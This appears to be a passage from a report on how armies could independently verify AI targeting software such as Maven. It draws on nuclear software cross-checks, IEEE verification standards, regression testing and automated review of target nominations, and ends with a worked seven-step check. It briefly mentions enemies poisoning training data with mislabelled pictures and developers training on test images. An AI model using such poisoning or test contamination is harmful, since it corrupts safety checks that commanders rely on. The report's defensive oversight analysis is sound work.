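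### An outside organisation that looks for sabotage

For nuclear weapons, the U.S. Air Force also checks the software itself. Its most demanding method is Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, described in its *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). An outside organisation examines the software throughout its development and must show that it performs its critical functions correctly and does nothing else that could contribute to a nuclear accident or an unauthorised launch. The organisation also searches for deliberate faults, whereas most testing assumes that faults are accidental. The wider standards in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) likewise cover unauthorised actions by digital as well as physical means.

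The independence rules are unusually specific. The developer and the examiner must not belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, they must not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. The developer must not hire a former examiner onto the same program for at least three years. Examiners sign nondisclosure agreements and must not give the developer their test plans or methods. They assemble their own tools and send their report directly to the Air Force's safety centre. The program office seeking certification chooses the examiner, but the safety centre must approve the choice.

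The examiners must read the source code and not just the documentation. At the end, they rebuild the program from its source and compare the result, bit for bit, with what the developer delivered. A match shows that the weapon will run the program they examined.

Several of these rules would be even more useful for learned software. Secret tests prevent developers from training a model on the test pictures, deliberately or by accident, which would raise its score without making it better at recognising trucks elsewhere. The search for sabotage would extend to the training data, because an enemy could slip mislabelled pictures into it. An army can also compare a model's files bit for bit, as with any other program, to confirm that its analysts use the version that passed the tests. Rebuilding the model from its training data is harder, because training usually involves random choices and two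 runs rarely give identical results.

The method fails at reading the code. The Air Force wants all source code, even code that another program generated, to be intelligible and easy to audit. An auditor can read the program that runs a target model, but the model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that training produced, and nobody can tell by reading them why the model identified a lorry as a tank.

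The method also needs a complete statement of what the software may do. People can write one for a nuclear weapon because it has few critical actions, such as arming, launching and releasing. An examiner can prove that a weapon accepts only the coordinates an authorised person entered, but the analysis doesn't cover whether those coordinates belong to a depot or a fruit store. "Label a building a depot only if it is one" is a clear requirement, but no examination of the software can show that the model will always meet it in a town that was not in its training data.

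In most discussions of AI targeting, people focus on testing the model and take the target database as given. The Air Force's definition of software suggests a useful change, because it includes scripts, settings and data files that affect how a weapon system operates. If an army treated its target database the same way, each entry would need an owner, a version number and a new check after a set time.

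The Air Force was rewriting this manual in June 2025, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), so some details may have changed.

### Separate people, managers and money

Few programs undergo a nuclear cross-check. Independent verification and validation, which the engineering body IEEE covers in its standard 1012, is more common. The current edition, IEEE (2025), distinguishes between whether a piece of development work meets its requirements and whether the finished product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. The depth of checking depends on the system's integrity level, a grade that appears alongside a risk-based scheme in the earlier edition, IEEE (2012).

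Testers count as independent only if they are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Jabatan Digital Negara's *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook, requires all three at every stage from requirements to maintenance. Technical independence means the testers use their own people and judgement. Managerial independence means the developer can't tell them what to leave out. Financial independence means nobody can cut their budget for finding a problem. The US civilian harm mitigation teams show why managerial and financial independence matter, since the Pentagon's leadership could shrink the teams and leave them out of planning the strikes on Iran.

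NASA describes the goal of verification as independent conclusions based on objective evidence, such as a project's records, its particular risks and the software's intended behaviour. For ordinary software, these records include requirements, designs and code. Testers of a model that identifies targets would want to know where each training picture came from, who labelled it and how that person knew what it showed.

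Validation carries over better than verification because testers can run a model on pictures from the region where an army will use it and count the mistakes, even if they can't explain them. But the three kinds of independence all concern organisations, and an independent organisation can still use bad data. If the testers score the model against the army's list of known depots, and that list includes the sheds, they will mark the model's wrong label as correct. They would need sites their own people have confirmed, for example on the ground or from records captured later.

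Testers report on the tool as a whole, usually before it is used on any target. A commander can learn from their work how far to trust the model in general and which kinds of buildings it tends to get wrong, so that analysts can check those more closely.

### Legal review, and testing again after each change

Lawyers review a new weapon before an army uses it, to decide whether its use would be lawful. This assumes that the weapon in the field will be the one they reviewed, which is nearly true of a rifle, but software can change every week. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons addresses this by requiring legal review when the military buys or modifies such a system, according to Just Security. The policy largely excludes software that only nominates targets. It can also be hard to decide what counts as modifying software. A lawyer would recognise a new warhead as a modification, but it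 is less clear whether the term covers retraining on last month's images, connecting a new data source, or lowering the score needed to put a person on a target list.

The U.S. Air Force has a stricter rule for some commercial equipment that it uses with nuclear weapons. Under *DAFMAN 91-118* (2020), this equipment counts as certified only in its original condition and intended environment. A change to its steering, brakes or software that could affect safety needs new approval. Before fielding targeting software, an army could write a similar list of changes that need new approval, and include moves to a new region. Maven's models did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, although the software was the same.

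Engineers repeat their tests after approved changes to software, a practice called regression testing. The U.S. Air Force requires it for modified nuclear software that doesn't need a full new cross-check analysis. The amount of testing depends on which parts of the program changed. Because a small change can affect distant parts of the program, the Air Force's manual recommends running every test that shows critical signals work only when authorised. If the modified software does need a new cross-check analysis, the examiners must also look at every component it connects to.

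This assumes engineers can point to what changed. Retraining can alter all of a model's numbers at once, so there may be no unchanged part for testers to skip, and the average score can hide new mistakes. Suppose the old version mislabels 500 of 10,000 test pictures and the new one mislabels 400. Of those 400 mistakes, 150 might be on pictures the old version got right, and those pictures might all show refrigerated lorries. Testers therefore have to compare the two versions picture by picture, and someone has to decide whether the new mistakes are acceptable.

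A model can also become less accurate even when nobody has changed it. Just Security warns that models may contain patterns from old wars, such as the signs of a car bomb, and that these patterns could produce wrong nominations where car bombs are rare. Testing only after software updates would miss this, so an army would also have to test at regular intervals on recent pictures.

Repeated testing does not have to take months. In 2022, the Air Force added a section on continuous delivery (releasing software in small, frequent updates) to its manual, so even the nuclear rules allow some of it.

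Tests are useful only if somebody can act on a bad result. The Air Force's safety office may withdraw equipment's certification when analysis, testing or experience in use shows that it isn't safe enough. Any Air Force agency may recommend this. The office can also restrict a single item at any time, for any reason. The ICRC wants a similar power to withdraw systems, and the Air Force arrangement has the advantage that the unit using the equipment does not make the decision. For targeting software, an outside office could restrict one model, or use in one region, and leave the rest running, which commanders would find easier to accept than switching off the whole platform.

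### Letting software check the recommendation

Unlike these methods, a second program can check a thousand buildings in an evening. It could compare every target with the latest daytime picture, a public map, the no-strike list and the notifications from aid organisations, and it would check the last target as thoroughly as the first. In Minab, the football pitch had been visible in satellite pictures for years, and a program that only checked whether the pictures still matched the database entry would have had a good chance of flagging the site.

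The functions that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike reportedly do something similar. According to a person familiar with the work, cited in the Los Angeles Times, the functions search for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and they had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it comes from one unnamed source. Nobody has published how many anomalies the functions caught, how many of those would have led to a wrong strike, or how many errors the functions missed.

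A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, goes further and proposes that Western armies redesign their oversight. Its author argues that they can't keep its present form and also use AI at full speed. AI could remind commanders of relevant precedents, warn them of allies' sensitivities, and act as a "live red team" that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The author wants allied governments to agree now, before armies have fully integrated these systems, on which judgements people must keep.

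The article distinguishes whether a strike would be lawful from whether it would be wise. British doctrine assigns the first question to a legal adviser and the second to a policy adviser. In the article's main example, an enemy commander responsible for many deaths is about to leave a compound, and striking him would be lawful. But he is talking to a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire, and the strike would almost certainly end those talks. The author accepts that no algorithm can resolve this dilemma. An AI red team could still help by making sure the officer deciding has heard about the talks.

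Challenging facts is the more promising use, because an analyst can check whether the challenge is right. If a program objects that the sheds have a loading ramp for fruit, an analyst can look for the ramp, but an objection that the strike would be unwise gives the analyst little to test. The author also believes that commanders have every incentive to want such challenges, since mistakes can end their careers. The reports on Minab suggest otherwise, since senior commanders there allegedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. An automated objection would need the same protection as a human one, so that nobody who wants the strike can dismiss it without new evidence.

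Suppose 50 of 1,000 targets are based on outdated entries, and analysts who glance at every target catch 15 of the 50. A program that compares every target with recent pictures flags 40 of the 50, along with 38 targets whose entries are current. If analysts spend half an hour on each flag and resolve it correctly, they need 39 hours, compared with 500 to check every target that way. Even if they stop glancing at unflagged targets, only ten outdated entries get through, down from 35.

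Now suppose the program can read only the database, and finds ten outdated entries whose fields contradict each other. If the analysts again stop checking the rest, they miss 40 outdated entries, five more than with no program. So an army should find out what data its program can read before it lets anyone trust the entries the program hasn't flagged.

### Where an automated check falls short

New images reduce the problem of shared data but don't remove it. If the checker and the nominating model learned from the same labelled images, both may mistake fruit lorries for army trucks. The studies of language models found that even models from competing companies can make the same errors. The checker therefore needs a different question as well as a different source. If asked again whether the vehicles look military, it could easily repeat the mistake. It could instead be asked whether anything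 has changed since the date of the entry, or whether people without uniforms come and go, because the answers might contradict the label.

A checker for false targets also reviews only what it receives. War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which software arranges the options before a commander sees them. If the software ranks only ways of bombing a site, reviewing that ranking won't bring up the option of watching the site for another day. The article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can also use up the time the machine saved, so it treats the ability to audit these systems as essential. Investigators of the 2021 Kabul strike could reconstruct what analysts had seen and assumed, but they would learn much less from a target nomination that nobody could trace.

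Palantir built both the platform and the functions that review its targets. The Air Force's rules for nuclear software bar a company from serving as the outside examiner of its own product. Those rules don't apply to Maven, and a vendor's check is better than none. But the vendor can change the check in an update, and it has a commercial interest in not constantly interrupting users. The army needs test cases that the vendor has never seen, and the right to run them after every update.

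The Los Angeles Times also reports that several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some of them with high-level clearances inside Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. The command needs their help and the arrangement isn't improper, but it makes independent verification harder because the people who understand the system best work for the company that sells it.

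Palantir's contracts reportedly leave the quality of the data mainly to the government. This is reasonable, because Palantir did not classify the Minab site and could not send anyone to look at it. But some users thought the software was checking the information for them, and no particular officer seems to have been responsible for knowing whether anyone had checked it.

Palantir denies responsibility for finding faults in the intelligence, but that division of responsibility is harder to defend now that the company has reportedly built a product feature that finds them. The government can stay responsible for the accuracy of each entry, while the vendor takes responsibility for whether the feature works as described. A contract could, for instance, require the feature to flag 95 percent of entries more than two years old in a test the army designs. Each target's page could then list which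 checks the software had run and which it had not, with notes such as "no daytime image compared", so that analysts don't take the absence of a warning to mean that the entry passed.

### Checking the sheds

An army could combine these methods to check one recommendation. Suppose the software has nominated the sheds, which the database still lists as a vehicle depot. In the table, "tested" means that people have tried the step in an experiment or in operations and reported the results. None of the published tests took place in a targeting cell.

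| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the proposal | The system stores the label, the coordinates, the model's version and the date of every source, and computes a digest | Untested for targets |
| 2. Automatic review | A separate program reports that the depot entry is four years old and that the file has no daytime picture | Untested: reportedly in use in Maven, with no published results |
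| 3. First judgement | An analyst sees the site among others, without the software's label, and writes "cannot tell" | Tested: many people who judged first still gave way to the machine |
| 4. New source | Staff order a daytime picture or ask someone who knows the town | Tested in missile warning, where separate sensor data exposed false alarms |
| 5. Second person | A reviewer from outside the command sees the new picture but not the first verdict, and can stop the strike | Untested for targets, though nuclear crews have a similar duty to stop wrong acts |
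| 6. Exact approval | The commander approves one digest, and the approval lapses after 24 hours or if anything in the proposal changes | Untested for targets |
| 7. Record and correction | Staff save each decision with a name, time and reason, correct the entry and look for others like it | Untested as a way to prevent later errors |

At the fourth step, the picture shows women carrying baskets past a stack of crates. The reviewer stops the strike at the fifth step, so the commander never receives a proposal to approve. A superior who wants the sheds back on the list must provide evidence more recent than the picture.

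Most of the delay comes from waiting for daylight. If people spend a total of 45 minutes on the case, checking all of the roughly 340 targets struck per day in Iran the same way would take 255 hours of work a day, or 32 people on eight-hour shifts. The automatic review could reduce this work by sending only doubtful targets through steps three to five, but an army should not rely on it for this until it knows how many errors the review misses.

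A crew about to fire a launcher doesn't have time for all seven steps. The system can still freeze the proposal and compare it with the no-strike list in a second or so, and the crew can take half a minute to look through another camera. If there is no time for a second reviewer, the unit fires without one and reports the exception to an outside office afterwards, as a nuclear crew would after an emergency.

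An army could test the whole procedure without risk to anyone by using old target files for places whose real use it later learned. It could give the same 200 files, 40 of them wrong, to two teams whose members had never worked on the cases, one using its present procedure and the other using these steps. If the first team caught 20 of the 40 errors and the second caught 32, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The army would also see how many of the 160 correct targets each team rejected and how long each took.
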